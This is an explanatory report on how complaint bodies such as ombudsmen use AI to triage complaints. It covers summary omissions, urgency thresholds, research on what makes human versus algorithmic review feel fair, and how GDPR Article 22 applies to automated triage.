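# Human review and appeal when AI helps sort complaints and disputes

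## How AI sorts complaints, and where a case can go wrong

An ombudsman is an official who looks into complaints from the public about organisations such as government departments, landlords or banks. Consumer dispute schemes and government grievance services do similar work. None of these is a court, and this report uses the term "complaint body" for all of them. Before anyone investigates, the body has to sort complaints and disputes by eligibility, urgency, subject and sometimes likely result, a process called triage. Staff used to do this by reading the letters, but a growing number of bodies now give parts of the work to artificial intelligence (AI), which may summarise a letter, choose a team for it or estimate how urgent it is.

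Software sorts some cases wrongly, as staff do, and the person affected may then want a human review. In a human review, a person reconsiders the case or the triage result and has the power to change it. Whether anyone asks for a review, and what it can fix, depends a good deal on where the mistake happened.

### Why complaint bodies turn to triage tools

Most of the pressure comes from rising caseloads. England's Housing Ombudsman (2026), which handles complaints about social landlords, accepted 2,253 cases for investigation in 2020-21 and over 13,000 in 2025-26, and it expects a further 60% rise in 2026-27. Complaints to the European Ombudsman (2026), who deals with the EU's own administration, rose by 54% in 2025, from 2,264 to 3,490. The office attributes part of this rise to AI tools that suggest the Ombudsman to people looking for help. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority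 received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, 23% more than a year before, according to Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system*.

Many complaints have also become longer. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, estimated from a small sample that AI had contributed to up to 35% of the replies to its initial assessments. Paid representatives have sent it error-filled submissions of about 200 pages in response to a provisional decision of six to eight pages. New Zealand's insurance and financial services ombudsman has seen complaints of 300 pages, according to *AI-written complaints too long and often wrong, ombudsman says* (*insuranceNEWS.com.au*). AI also helps people with language barriers or neurodevelopmental conditions to put their case, as Harris (2026)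 points out in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*. But caseworkers then have to check for invented laws and invented past decisions.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) examines 84 surges in demand across 12 countries, drawn from 2,288 candidate services. An official or a reputable outside source had attributed each surge to the public's use of AI. Requests had become longer or more complex in 76 of the 84 cases, and more numerous in 50. Governments responded by introducing AI tools in 21 cases, a quarter of the total, and by adding barriers such as fees in 14. The method cannot show that AI caused any of the surges, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Longer letters give busy staff more reason to rely on a summary, but also increase the amount of detail that a summary can omit.

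*AI Appeals Processor* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a classifier that labels and routes Russian-language letters that citizens send to a government agency. Average handling time fell from 22.5 minutes to about 10, even though an officer still confirmed every label. These figures are rough, because Beskorovainyi led the development of the commercial product and gives no protocol for the timings.

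### One complaint, from arrival to outcome

In an invented example, a tenant sends a six-page letter to a housing complaint body. The first three pages describe damp that has spread through two bedrooms since October, and three visits by the landlord's contractor, who repainted each time. On page four she mentions that her six-year-old son has asthma and has needed hospital treatment twice since the mould appeared. The last two pages list her calls and emails. A language model then writes a summary for the intake staff: "Damp and mould in two bedrooms since October, landlord has attended three times, tenant wants repairs and compensation." The summary is accurate but leaves out the son's asthma, and because the urgency tool works from the summary, it ranks the case as routine.

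Software may act on such a letter at six points.

| Point | What goes in | What comes out | What a mistake costs the person | Would the person notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in the form | Answers, a letter or an email | Completed fields, follow-up questions, suggested wording | A wrong date or lost detail that later steps inherit | Probably, if the person sees the finished form; not if staff complete it from a letter |
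| Summarising | The letter and attachments | A short text for staff | A fact that matters drops out of sight | No, unless the body shows the person the summary |
| Routing | The letter or its summary | A subject label, a team or an officer | Lost weeks; the right specialist never sees the case | Sometimes, and late, when the wrong team writes |
| Scoring urgency | The letter or its summary | A score, a flag or a place in the queue | Delay while the harm goes on | Hardly ever: it looks like an ordinary backlog |
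| Checking eligibility | Dates, the organisation complained of, the subject, earlier replies | Acceptance, refusal or a request for more | No investigation at all, and perhaps a missed deadline elsewhere | Yes, a refusal arrives, though the person may take it as final |
| Recommending an outcome | The case file | A proposed finding or remedy | A wrong result that carries an official's name | The result, yes; the software's part in it, often not |

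Screening out means closing or refusing a case at the eligibility stage, without an investigation. It does the most damage in a single step, but the person gets a letter they can object to. When a summary omits something or a case is placed low in the queue, the tenant gets only an acknowledgement and then waits.

How long she waits depends on her place in the queue. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about Australian government agencies, usually takes complaints in order of arrival but can move one up for urgency, sensitivity or vulnerability. A child with asthma sleeping in a mouldy bedroom is the kind of case that rule is meant for. Without the detail about the child, her complaint would look much like many others, since leaks, damp and mould accounted for 40% of the compensation in the Housing Ombudsman (2025) annual review. The Housing Ombudsman now aims to resolve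 80% of cases within 12 months and all of them within 18. Under targets like those, ranking her complaint as routine could leave her son in the same room for a second winter.

A mistake in one step can also affect later steps. In the tenant's case, the routing and eligibility check were right, and even the urgency score was reasonable for the text the tool received. Anyone who checked the ranking against the summary would have approved it. One summary can feed several steps. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AI Transparency Statement*, the office uses AI summaries both to allocate complaints and to set their priority, though never to decide what action to take. The tenant would still lose months, even though no one had decided what action to take.

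Software at the first point might have saved her. South Australia's energy and water ombudsman uses AI to ask people follow-up questions as they complete its online form, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*. A question about the health of people in the home would have put the asthma in its own field instead of on page four.

People often do not know that a triage tool exists. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, scans about 25,000 letters a day for signs that the writer is vulnerable, according to its *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*. The Independent cites reports that the department does not tell claimants about the scanning.

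### How the tools work

The simplest tools follow rules written in advance, such as refusing a complaint about an organisation outside the scheme or flagging any letter that contains the words "no heating". Staff can read a rule and see why it applied. But a rule that looks for particular words will miss a letter that describes the same problem differently.

A trained classifier gets its weights from past cases that staff have labelled. DWP has one that picks out urgent messages from those benefit claimants send through their online accounts, which is the same job as complaint triage. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes it in unusual detail. The program searches each message for words and phrases, gives each one it finds a weight, and combines the weights into a probability that the message is urgent. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, the message appears in red on the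 case manager's screen.

A classifier can be more accurate than staff and still make many mistakes. Beskorovainyi describes one that sorts letters into complaints, applications and proposals. It labelled 78% of 1,500 test letters correctly, compared with 67% for individual officers. Beskorovainyi inspected 100 of its errors and found that 42 involved letters with two purposes, such as reporting a broken lift and asking for its repair, so no single label could be right. The model also processed at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of each letter, so a model with that limit would miss most of a six-page letter.

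Language models don't need a list of phrases to sort letters. DWP's letter scanner uses a language model to estimate, for each theme in a set, the probability that a letter's text supports the statement that the letter concerns that theme. The themes include financial hardship and domestic abuse. A fixed set of themes misses any problem that nobody thought to include. The Financial Ombudsman Service has a similar worry about the triage tools of banks and insurers, which it thinks could filter out complex or unusual vulnerabilities.

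Language models also write the summaries, and their typical fault is omission. The closest evidence comes from hospitals. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, summarise 25 hospital stays. A second program searched the notes for important sentences that the summary had missed, and two clinicians judged its top ten candidates for each stay. In 24 of the 25 stays, both clinicians confirmed at least one omission that mattered. However, they often disagreed about individual sentences. At least one of them accepted 141 of the 250 candidates, but both accepted only 71. The experiment also included no decoys, so it doesn't show how readily the clinicians would have accepted a sentence that the summary was right to leave out. An earlier evaluation that Lin and colleagues cite found 46 omissions but only five invented statements in 147 AI summaries of patient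 charts.

A reader can check an invented statement against the letter, but an omitted fact leaves no words in the summary to check, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) note in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. The only sure way to find an omission is to go back to the source. Omissions may also affect some groups more than others. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, made male and female versions of 617 English care records and compared the summaries. Google's Gemma, a 2024 model, described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. Meta's Llama 3, from the same year, showed no such difference, so a body has to test the particular model it uses.

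### Thresholds and missed cases

A missed case is one that deserved priority or acceptance but that triage ranked low or screened out. A false alarm is an ordinary case flagged as urgent. Lowering the threshold produces fewer missed cases but more false alarms.

Recall is the share of truly urgent cases that a tool flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly urgent. For its message classifier in 2024, DWP reports recall of 79.7% and precision of 15.3%. At those rates, for every 1,000 urgent messages, the tool flags 797, misses 203, and also flags about 4,400 that are not urgent. This may be a reasonable trade-off because urgent messages are rare among the roughly two million that arrive each month, a false alarm takes a case manager little time to check, and staff still read and answer the unflagged messages. The same 203 misses would be far more serious in an organisation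 where nobody opened unflagged messages for months.

The threshold for flagging a case as urgent should depend on how the harm of missing an urgent case compares with the harm of a false alarm. If *M* is the harm from a missed urgent case, *F* is the harm from a false alarm, and *p* is the probability that a given case is urgent, then leaving the case unflagged has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, and flagging it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Flagging is better when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). A body that considers a missed case 20 times as bad as a false alarm should flag every case with a probability above 1/21, or a little under 5%. If it considers a miss only five times as bad, the threshold rises to about 17%. The ratio is a policy judgement, even where a data scientist sets it. The rule also assumes accurate probabilities and enough staff to look at every flagged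 case. With too few staff, false alarms also delay the urgent cases that were correctly flagged.

Recall is much harder to measure than precision because someone has to search the unflagged cases as well as check the flagged ones. DWP trained and tested its classifier on flags from specialist staff, who had looked only at messages containing particular keywords. The department acknowledges that urgent messages without those words may be counted as non-urgent in the data. If the 2024 recall figure of 79.7% was based on similar labels, the true recall is probably lower.

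Lowering the threshold would not have helped the tenant much. Suppose her full letter would have scored 0.30, but the summary scored 0.03 and the threshold was 0.10. To catch her case from the summary, the body would have to flag every complaint scoring 0.03 or higher, which would probably include most of its damp complaints. A person or another program would need to go back to her letter instead.

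### What the tenant can ask for

Someone in her position can make four requests, each with different results. In a human review, a person with the power to move her case reads the letter through to page four and changes the ranking. The reviewer may be on the same team, and she can ask for a review even if there is no formal decision to challenge.

An appeal can only follow a decision, and a different person or body decides the appeal. At the Financial Ombudsman Service, for instance, a case can go from the initial assessment to an ombudsman for a final decision. The tenant has no decision to appeal yet, but she would if the body screened out her complaint or found for the landlord.

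An explanation tells a complainant how the body ranked her case. It doesn't change the ranking, but it can help her spot a mistake and ask for a review. For example, if she reported a risk to health and the body replied that her case was routine because the summary mentioned no such risk, she would know that the summary had left it out. The Financial Ombudsman Service wants the financial regulator to make clear that consumers can request both a human review and a plain English explanation where AI influenced an outcome.

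A service complaint is about how the body handling a case has treated the person who brought it. It might cover slow replies, a lost attachment, or perhaps the body's use of AI, for which the Commonwealth Ombudsman has a dedicated email address. The complaint may lead to an apology or a change of practice, but it normally does not affect the case itself.

Complaint bodies may not think of a triage result as something to review. In the public records for both of its tools, DWP enters "N/A" under appeals and review. For the letter scanner, it explains that the output does not affect the award or amount of any benefit. The tenant is also unlikely to use the right word for what she wants. If she writes only to ask why nothing has happened, staff may log her message as a service complaint, apologise for the delay and leave the case ranked as routine.

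## What makes a review feel fair, and whether it must be done by a person

Suppose staff do recognise the tenant's message as a request for review, and someone looks at her case again. She will care most about whether it moves up the queue, but she will also judge how the body handled the review, including whether anyone let her explain and whether the reviewer seemed to have read her letter. Psychologists use the term procedural justice for how fair people find an authority's decision process, apart from whether they won.

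Most of the research on what makes a review feel fair comes from courts, police forces and workplaces. More recent experiments deal with decisions by algorithms, though hardly any involve complaint bodies. There is fairly strong evidence that people want a chance to speak, but the evidence that the reviewer has to be human is much more mixed.

### Control, voice and respect

John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, set out the founding theory in *Procedural Justice* (1975). They distinguished decision control, the power to settle the outcome, from process control, the power to choose and present the evidence. People give up decision control when they go to a judge. In laboratory disputes, people preferred procedures that left the evidence to the parties and the decision to a neutral outsider. Thibaut and Walker thought people want to present their own case because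 they expect a better result from it. If that were the only reason, people would not value a chance to speak that could not affect the result.

*Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) tested whether having a say makes a procedure feel fairer, even when it cannot change the outcome. Students were given a task and a target for how much of it to complete. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as the fairest, but even those who spoke too late rated it as fairer than those with no say did. Feeling in control explained only part of the benefit of speaking.

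For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and the courts, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Their views of these authorities depended heavily on how fairly they thought officials had acted, and not just on whether the result suited them. In his work, Tyler identifies four things that people look for: a voice, neutrality (the official applies the same rules to everyone and goes by the facts), respect, and motives they believe are trustworthy. A reviewer could give the tenant all four and still turn her down.

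The outcome still matters. In research on political leaders, Tyler, Rasinski and McGraw (1985) found that the fairness of outcomes explained almost twice as much of people's satisfaction with those outcomes as the fairness of procedures did. Procedures tend to matter more for what people think of the institution. After a good review, the tenant might trust the complaint body more but still be just as angry about the mould.

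Naomi Creutzfeldt and Ben Bradford surveyed recent users of ombudsman services in the United Kingdom for *Dispute Resolution Outside of Courts* (2016) and found that those who thought the procedure fair were more willing to accept the decision. Creutzfeldt's *What Do We Expect from an Ombudsman?* (2016) compares German and British users and describes four roles that people want an ombudsman to play: interpreter, advocate, ally and instrument. The roles of advocate and ally are awkward for an office that has to be neutral. Someone who wanted an ally may find a neutral review cold, whether or not a computer was involved.

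### Experiments with algorithms

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake, Miller and Velloso asked people how they would want an algorithm's decision reviewed. Participants chose between review processes that differed in who did the review, how it worked and how long it took. They preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. In a separate survey, people rated human review with participation as the fairest. Some of their reasons were about dignity and being properly understood, but they also thought this kind of review gave them the best chance of winning.

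Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) followed up on that last reason in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, proposing that people favour human reviewers because they expect a human to be easier to influence. People with a stronger desire for control over their own lives did prefer human review more strongly. Participants valued contact with the reviewer as a way to influence the result and to make sure the reviewer understood. This is close to what Thibaut and Walker had argued nearly 50 years earlier. The finding is slightly uncomfortable for complaint bodies. Influence is harmless when it means pointing a reviewer to relevant evidence, but a persuasive complainant may also get a better result than a less articulate person with the same complaint.

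Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, separated three safeguards that often come together: an explanation, a human check on the original decision and a right to contest it. Their 267 online participants read about Kim, an invented bank customer whose loan application had just been rejected. Some versions of the story explained the rejection. In some, a bank employee checked the system's decision whenever the system had low confidence in it. Kim had either no way to contest the decision, a right to object and add information before the same system reassessed the application, or a right to a completely new decision by a different person, who would use only the original information.

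The right to contest accounted for about 14% of the variation in ratings of procedural fairness, leaving aside the variation due to the other factors. The human check made no detectable difference, and the data were about seven times more likely if it had no effect than if it had one. Explanations improved ratings of the information Kim received, but not the overall rating of the procedure. The two ways of contesting scored about the same. Participants also rated how much voice and influence Kim had, on a scale from −3 to 3:

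| What Kim could do | Voice in the process | Influence over the result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and add information; the same system reassesses | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Ask a different person to decide again from the same information | −0.65 | −1.30 |

Every average is below zero. A right to contest persuaded participants that the bank could correct its mistakes, but they still thought Kim had little voice and hardly any influence.

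The experiment can't show that people don't mind who does the review, because the options differed both in who did it and in whether Kim could add information. Kim could add information only when the system did the reassessment, so the human reviewer had nothing new to consider. The experiment also left out the option that did best with Lyons and co-authors' participants, a human reviewer who lets the person take part. Participants in this experiment did rate the human route as more ethical, although Yurrita and colleagues had not planned that comparison. Participants were also rating a bank's promise of a review and did not go through one.

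The kind of human check also matters. An employee who sees only low-confidence decisions would probably never see the tenant's case, since a score of 0.03 looks like a confident "not urgent". Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave the human a larger role and got a different result. Their 223 participants read about a city looking for illegal holiday rentals. In one version the system decided alone, and in the other it only flagged suspicious properties for a person, who weighed each one and made the final decision.

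Participants saw the version with a human as more able and more benevolent. Whether a human was involved accounted for about 32% of the variation in perceived ability and 18% in perceived benevolence. In a further analysis, ratings of overall fairness were about 1.25 points higher with a human on a seven-point scale, apparently because people saw the decision-maker as more able and more honest. The average benevolence rating was still negative with a human, at −0.49, compared with −1.68 without one. Yurrita and colleagues suspect that these ratings were low partly because people cannot take their business to another city government, and the tenant can't easily take her complaint to another housing ombudsman either.

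The 2025 result revises the 2023 one, though the settings and the questions also differed. A process seems to look fairer when a human decides, but may not when a human only steps in if the software is unsure. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, found something similar using invented cases about policing, school admissions and refugee placement. People rated machine predictions with a lot of human involvement as fairest and full automation as least fair. These experiments concern the original decision, so applying them to a later review is an inference, though a reasonable one.

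*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) gives some evidence that a review can feel fair without a person doing it. In two experiments, people rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI judge, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision people could understand. An AI judge that did both could be rated as fair as a human judge who did neither. The remaining preference for humans had less to do with being heard than with doubts about whether the AI would be accurate and thorough. Those doubts may have weakened since, because the participants answered before most people had used a chatbot.

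The most discouraging result comes from a 2020 paper by Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* tested several forms of appeal against a social media platform's decisions to remove content. None made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, and none made people feel more in control. In their appeals, participants often went beyond the decision and objected to the use of automation or to the platform's inconsistency.

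This is hard to reconcile with the strong effect of contestability in Kim's case. One possible explanation is that a right of appeal seems more valuable in theory than it does to someone who has to write an appeal. Another is that people already distrusted Facebook. A complaint body may start with more trust, but it shouldn't assume that just having an appeal form will help much.

### The argument over a right to a human decision

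Even if people could learn to like machine review, they might still have a right to review by a person, and one argument for that right is about dignity. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study in four countries, found that people associated algorithmic decisions with a loss of flexibility and compassion. In *The AI-Powered Ombudsman*, Rusanov applies this concern to ombudsman work, arguing that when someone complains of bullying or discrimination, the lack of a human listener can make their isolation worse. The paper is theoretical, though, and offers no new evidence from users.

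Brennan-Marquez and Henderson give a more philosophical version in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). In their view, people who judge others should be people who could face the same kind of judgement themselves. An official who decides how long a child can wait in a damp bedroom might have children, and might one day have damp at home. A program has no experience of either, however well it does the job. The argument is strongest for criminal punishment. It is less clear that it applies to a place in a queue, although spending a winter in a damp bedroom is not trivial for a child.

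Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects the general case in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq examines the usual arguments for a human decision-maker, such as accuracy, participation, being given reasons and dignity, and finds that none reliably favours humans. People are often biased and inconsistent, and nobody can inspect an official's mind to see how they reached a decision. An organisation can test a machine on thousands of cases and correct a fault for everyone at once. Huq therefore proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which would also have to respect privacy, equality and due process.

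Some evidence about preferences supports Huq. According to Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, people's choices depended mostly on price, accuracy, stakes and speed. Someone who would choose a faster and more accurate machine gains little from a right to a slower human decision-maker. In Kim's case, too, a human check on the original decision slightly lowered people's ratings of consistency and freedom from bias.

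The tenant's case shows a difficulty with relying on calibration, at least in its narrow statistical sense. A tool is well calibrated if, among all the complaints to which it gives a 3% chance of being urgent, about 3% are urgent. Out of 1,000 such complaints, about 30 would be urgent, and hers could be one of them. The tool could be perfectly calibrated and still put her in the wrong place in the queue, because it never received the information in her letter that distinguishes her complaint from the non-urgent ones.

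Huq's good answer is to build a tool that reads whole letters. This would help all 30 people, including those who never think to ask for a review. Experience with review rights suggests that few people ask. So the example does not show that a person has to read the letter.

Abiri (2026) raises a different objection in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, arguing that people care not only whether a system gets things right but also who gave it the power to decide, what its reasons were and how they can challenge it. Social media made it much easier to publish and find things, yet many people never accepted that a few companies should set the rules for public speech. On this account, a complaint body could have an excellent triage tool and still face a public backlash over it. But this argument is about what people will accept, and people sometimes accept bad procedures. It also supports an impartial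 second look more than a human one.

The best reason to insist on a person may be that rules don't cover every case. Front-line officials interpret a policy as they apply it, and can take account of circumstances nobody considered when writing it. An algorithm applies the boundary it already has, and any correction for unusual circumstances comes later, as Yurrita and colleagues point out. Ombudsmen exist largely because ordinary administration sometimes fails people whose situations don't fit the rules. If the tenant's son had no diagnosis but had stopped sleeping, somebody would have to decide whether that counts as urgent, and answer for the decision. A language model can produce a sensible view on the question, but it cannot take responsibility for changing the body's policy. This reason is much weaker when the dispute is about whether a letter arrived on the 14th or the 15th.

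The two sides may be closer than they look. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Xia, Tomaino and colleagues (2023) study an arrangement in which the algorithm decides first and a human hears appeals, because having a human check every case before a decision reduces the algorithm's benefits. A complaint body could do the same and still test its tool as Huq recommends. Appeals would catch some cases that don't fit the rules, and the tests would protect people who never appeal.

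### Reviews that give voice without effect

In Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment, students felt better for having spoken even when it was too late to change the outcome. A complaint body could therefore run a sham review, in which it invites people to explain, thanks them warmly and changes nothing, and still get higher fairness ratings than a body with no review.

For example, if staff logged the tenant's message as a service complaint, the apology she got could satisfy all four of Tyler's tests and still leave her son in the same bedroom. Someone would have listened to her and replied politely. The reply might explain the delay by a rule that applies to everyone, and the member of staff who wrote it might sincerely wish her well.

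Robert MacCoun, in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005), called procedural fairness a double-edged sword because an authority can use it to win compliance without giving anything up. But in the late 1970s, Robert Folger and colleagues described a "frustration effect", in which people who suspect that their voice is only for show can feel worse about a bad result than if nobody had asked them. Abiri argues that the appeals and court-like bodies that social media companies have set up can make decisions less arbitrary, but that this "procedural polish" does not give a company the right to make the rules.

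An individual complainant usually can't tell a sham review from an honest one. Suppose 100 people ask for a review, and triage made a mistake in ten of their cases. In an honest and perfectly accurate review, those ten results would change and the other 90 people would get a polite refusal. In a sham review, all 100 would get one. The 90 would get the same letter either way, and the ten wrongly refused couldn't tell that their results should have changed.

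The pattern shows up only in the totals. If each request has a 10% chance of being justified, 100 honest and accurate reviews would change nothing only about once in 38,000 times. With just 20 reviews, this would happen about 12% of the time, so a small office may have no changed results by chance. A larger office could also have a triage tool so good that there was little to correct. To rule that out, someone independent would have to reopen a sample of the refusals and read the original letters. A satisfaction survey would not help, because the people who fill it in can't see what the reviewer missed.

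### What a review has to offer

If this evidence is right, the tenant should have her say before the reviewer decides. The body could send her the summary the tool used and ask what is missing. She would probably notice within a minute that it doesn't mention her son. A comment box sent with the final decision would be much less useful, even if it made her feel a little better.

The reviewer should then read the letter and anything she adds, and make a new decision about priority. The contrast between the 2023 and 2025 experiments suggests that people can distinguish a person who decides from one who monitors the software. The body also has to give the reviewer the power to move the case, or the new decision will have no effect.

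Speed matters more in appeals about a place in the queue than in most others. Lyons and co-authors' participants wanted a timely answer, and 47 of the 267 people who read about Kim mentioned speed as an advantage of leaving humans out. Even a careful review is of little use if it takes three months to decide whether a case was urgent. For these appeals, a phone call and a decision within a few days would be better than a formal exchange of letters.

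People may also need help to make their case. Yurrita and co-authors interviewed 21 people with experience of renting out their homes about how they would contest a public authority's algorithm. The interviewees wanted someone to help them make sense of the decision, support in challenging it and a clear account of who was responsible. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) begins with Lance Brown Eyes, who had a good idea why Facebook had suspended his account. The tenant, by contrast, won't have a good idea of the reasons for the ranking unless a named member of staff explains it to her.

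The reply should address what she wrote. If the reviewer leaves the case where it is, she should hear why her son's asthma did not change the ranking and where she can take the matter next. If the reviewer moves it, the body has also learned that its summaries can omit a child's illness. Abiri wants remedies to fix the rules as well as the individual result. Here, that would mean checking the other damp complaints, including those from people who never asked for a review, for illnesses that the summaries left out.

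## Deciding whether triage counts as an automated decision under the GDPR

If the tenant's complaint body is in an EU country, she may have a legal right to have a person look at her case. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that software makes about people on its own. Where the law allows such a decision, the person affected can usually ask for a human to step in.

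It is uncertain how far the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover triage. The examples in the preamble are an automatic refusal of online credit and recruitment with no human involved. A place in a queue is a less obvious case. The answer depends on what the software produces, what staff do with that output and how much harm the result can cause.

### The test in Article 22

A complaint body can work through five questions in order. If the answer to any of the first three is no, Article 22 does not apply.

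1. Is there a decision about an individual?
2. Does it rest solely on automated processing, with no meaningful human part?
3. Does it have legal effects for that person, or affect them in a similarly significant way?
4. Does an exception allow it?
5. If so, which safeguards must the body provide?

Article 22 can apply to any software, from a language model to a simple rule that rejects complaints older than 12 months. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health or reliability. An urgency score that picks up signs of illness is profiling.

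A solely automated decision with serious effects is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An ombudsman rarely has a contract with the people who complain. A body can rely on consent, but it then needs another way to handle complaints from people who refuse. Most public bodies would therefore need a law that authorises the decision, and that law must include measures to protect people.

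Even under an exception, a body can't base an automated decision on health data or other sensitive information unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. This makes urgency scoring difficult, because a tool needs health data, such as the son's asthma, to identify which damp bedrooms are dangerous. Under the GDPR's preamble, automated decisions also should not concern a child. The preamble is not binding in itself, but it is a reason for caution when a ranking affects how long a child lives with mould.

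The minimum safeguards would give the tenant the right to obtain human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. A related protection is the right to an explanation, which the EU's highest court interpreted in its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling.

Article 22 and its safeguards do not apply if a person makes a real decision before anything happens to the tenant. If software decides alone under one of the article's exceptions, she can demand human intervention afterwards. She is worst off when a member of staff has approved her ranking without reading her letter, because the body may then tell her that a human has already decided.

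### Why a credit score was a decision

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only passed on information and that its business customers made the decisions.

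The Court gave "decision" a broad meaning that can include the result of a calculation. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Because the bank "draws strongly" on the score, the Court held that producing the score was itself a decision that significantly affected the woman. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) calls this the difficult step, since nobody disputed that software produced the scores or that refusing credit was the type of decision Article 22 covers.

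The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection, which it closed by treating the score as a decision and making SCHUFA answerable for it. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its scoring. The bank would have had to explain its refusal, but generally would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

This reasoning does not fully apply to complaint bodies. The Court stressed that three parties were involved, whereas a complaint body often both runs the tool and acts on the result. It can't send the tenant to someone else for an explanation, unless it bought the tool from a supplier that keeps the workings secret. But the main point still applies fairly well. If staff nearly always follow the score, it largely determines the result, even when the complaint body produced the score itself.

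The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The body therefore has to find an exception before it switches the tool on, although the word "right" in the text could suggest that it may automate freely until someone objects. The tenant is protected even if she never learns that the tool exists, which matters because many people never do.

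A review form therefore can't make a prohibited tool lawful. In the arrangement described in the previous section, an algorithm decides first and a human hears appeals. Careful appeals would supply the safeguards, but if the algorithm's decisions have significant effects, the body would still need an exception under Article 22 to automate them.

The Court held that a national law giving that permission must provide at least the same three rights to obtain human intervention, comment and challenge the decision. That law must also require appropriate statistical methods and steps to correct inaccurate data and reduce errors. The GDPR's general rules on lawful, fair and accurate processing still apply.

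### The Dutch advice on automated selection

The most useful official guidance for triage comes from the Netherlands and concerns tax returns. The Dutch tax authority runs every income tax return through a set of selection rules. If a return triggers none of them, software issues the tax bill. Otherwise, an official may check the return first. After the SCHUFA judgment, the government wanted to know whether this selection was itself an automated decision. In March 2024 its lawyer, the State Advocate, advised that selecting someone for an extra check probably did affect them significantly. No Dutch law specifically authorised such profiling, so a great deal of government work looked potentially unlawful.

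The state secretary for taxation then asked the data protection authority for its view. The authority replied in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 10 October 2024). Its interpretation does not bind the courts, and the authority did not investigate how the tax office's system worked in practice.

The authority reads "decision" very widely, to include any choice a system makes that has consequences for an individual. The word has a much narrower, formal meaning in Dutch administrative law, and the authority suggests that "choice" or "act" would be a better translation of the EU term. "Profiling" is a similarly broad term. If software marks 1% of applications as risky, it has also profiled the other 99% as low-risk. By the same logic, the tenant's "routine" ranking is as much a result of profiling as another person's "urgent" one.

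Because "decision" and "profiling" are such broad terms, whether triage counts as an automated decision depends mostly on where a human enters the process and how serious the effects are.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens places human intervention between the automated decision and its consequences. The system may select a case by itself, as long as an official then judges whether anything should happen to the person. The official must be able to tell whether the selection was right in the particular case, which the authority thinks requires knowing how the selection works and how it influences the final result. If a computer in effect decides that someone gets a home visit, and the official who goes doesn't know how the selection rule works, the decision is still fully automated. The authority began consulting on more detailed guidance about intervention in 2025.

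On effects, the authority starts from guidelines by the EU's data protection authorities. These ask whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its effects would last, and whether it could lead to exclusion or discrimination. The authority then sorts the likely consequences of selection roughly as follows:

| Usually not significant | Can be significant |
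|---|---|
| Having to supply more information | A raised chance of serious consequences |
| The time and effort of an ordinary, expected check | A risk label that follows the person for a long time or into another setting |
| A higher chance that an official finds an error in the application | Repeated or self-reinforcing effects, such as intrusive checks year after year |
| Getting a tax bill later because of the check | Automatic sharing of the label with other bodies that may act on it |

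An ordinary check is usually not significant because anyone who applies for money or files a tax return can expect one. If the check finds a mistake, the person gets the result that the law prescribes for everyone in that position, in a reasoned decision that they can challenge. The authority does not regard losing the benefit of an undetected error as a serious harm. But a substantially higher chance of serious harm can be significant even before any harm occurs.

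Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concludes that the main question is whether a type of decision could affect people significantly. The effect on the particular person is not decisive, so a decision that helps someone can still fall under Article 22. The authority based this view partly on 2023 rulings by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal on Ola and Uber drivers. In those cases, automated decisions affected how much work drivers got, or involved accusations that could lead to the loss of a taxi licence.

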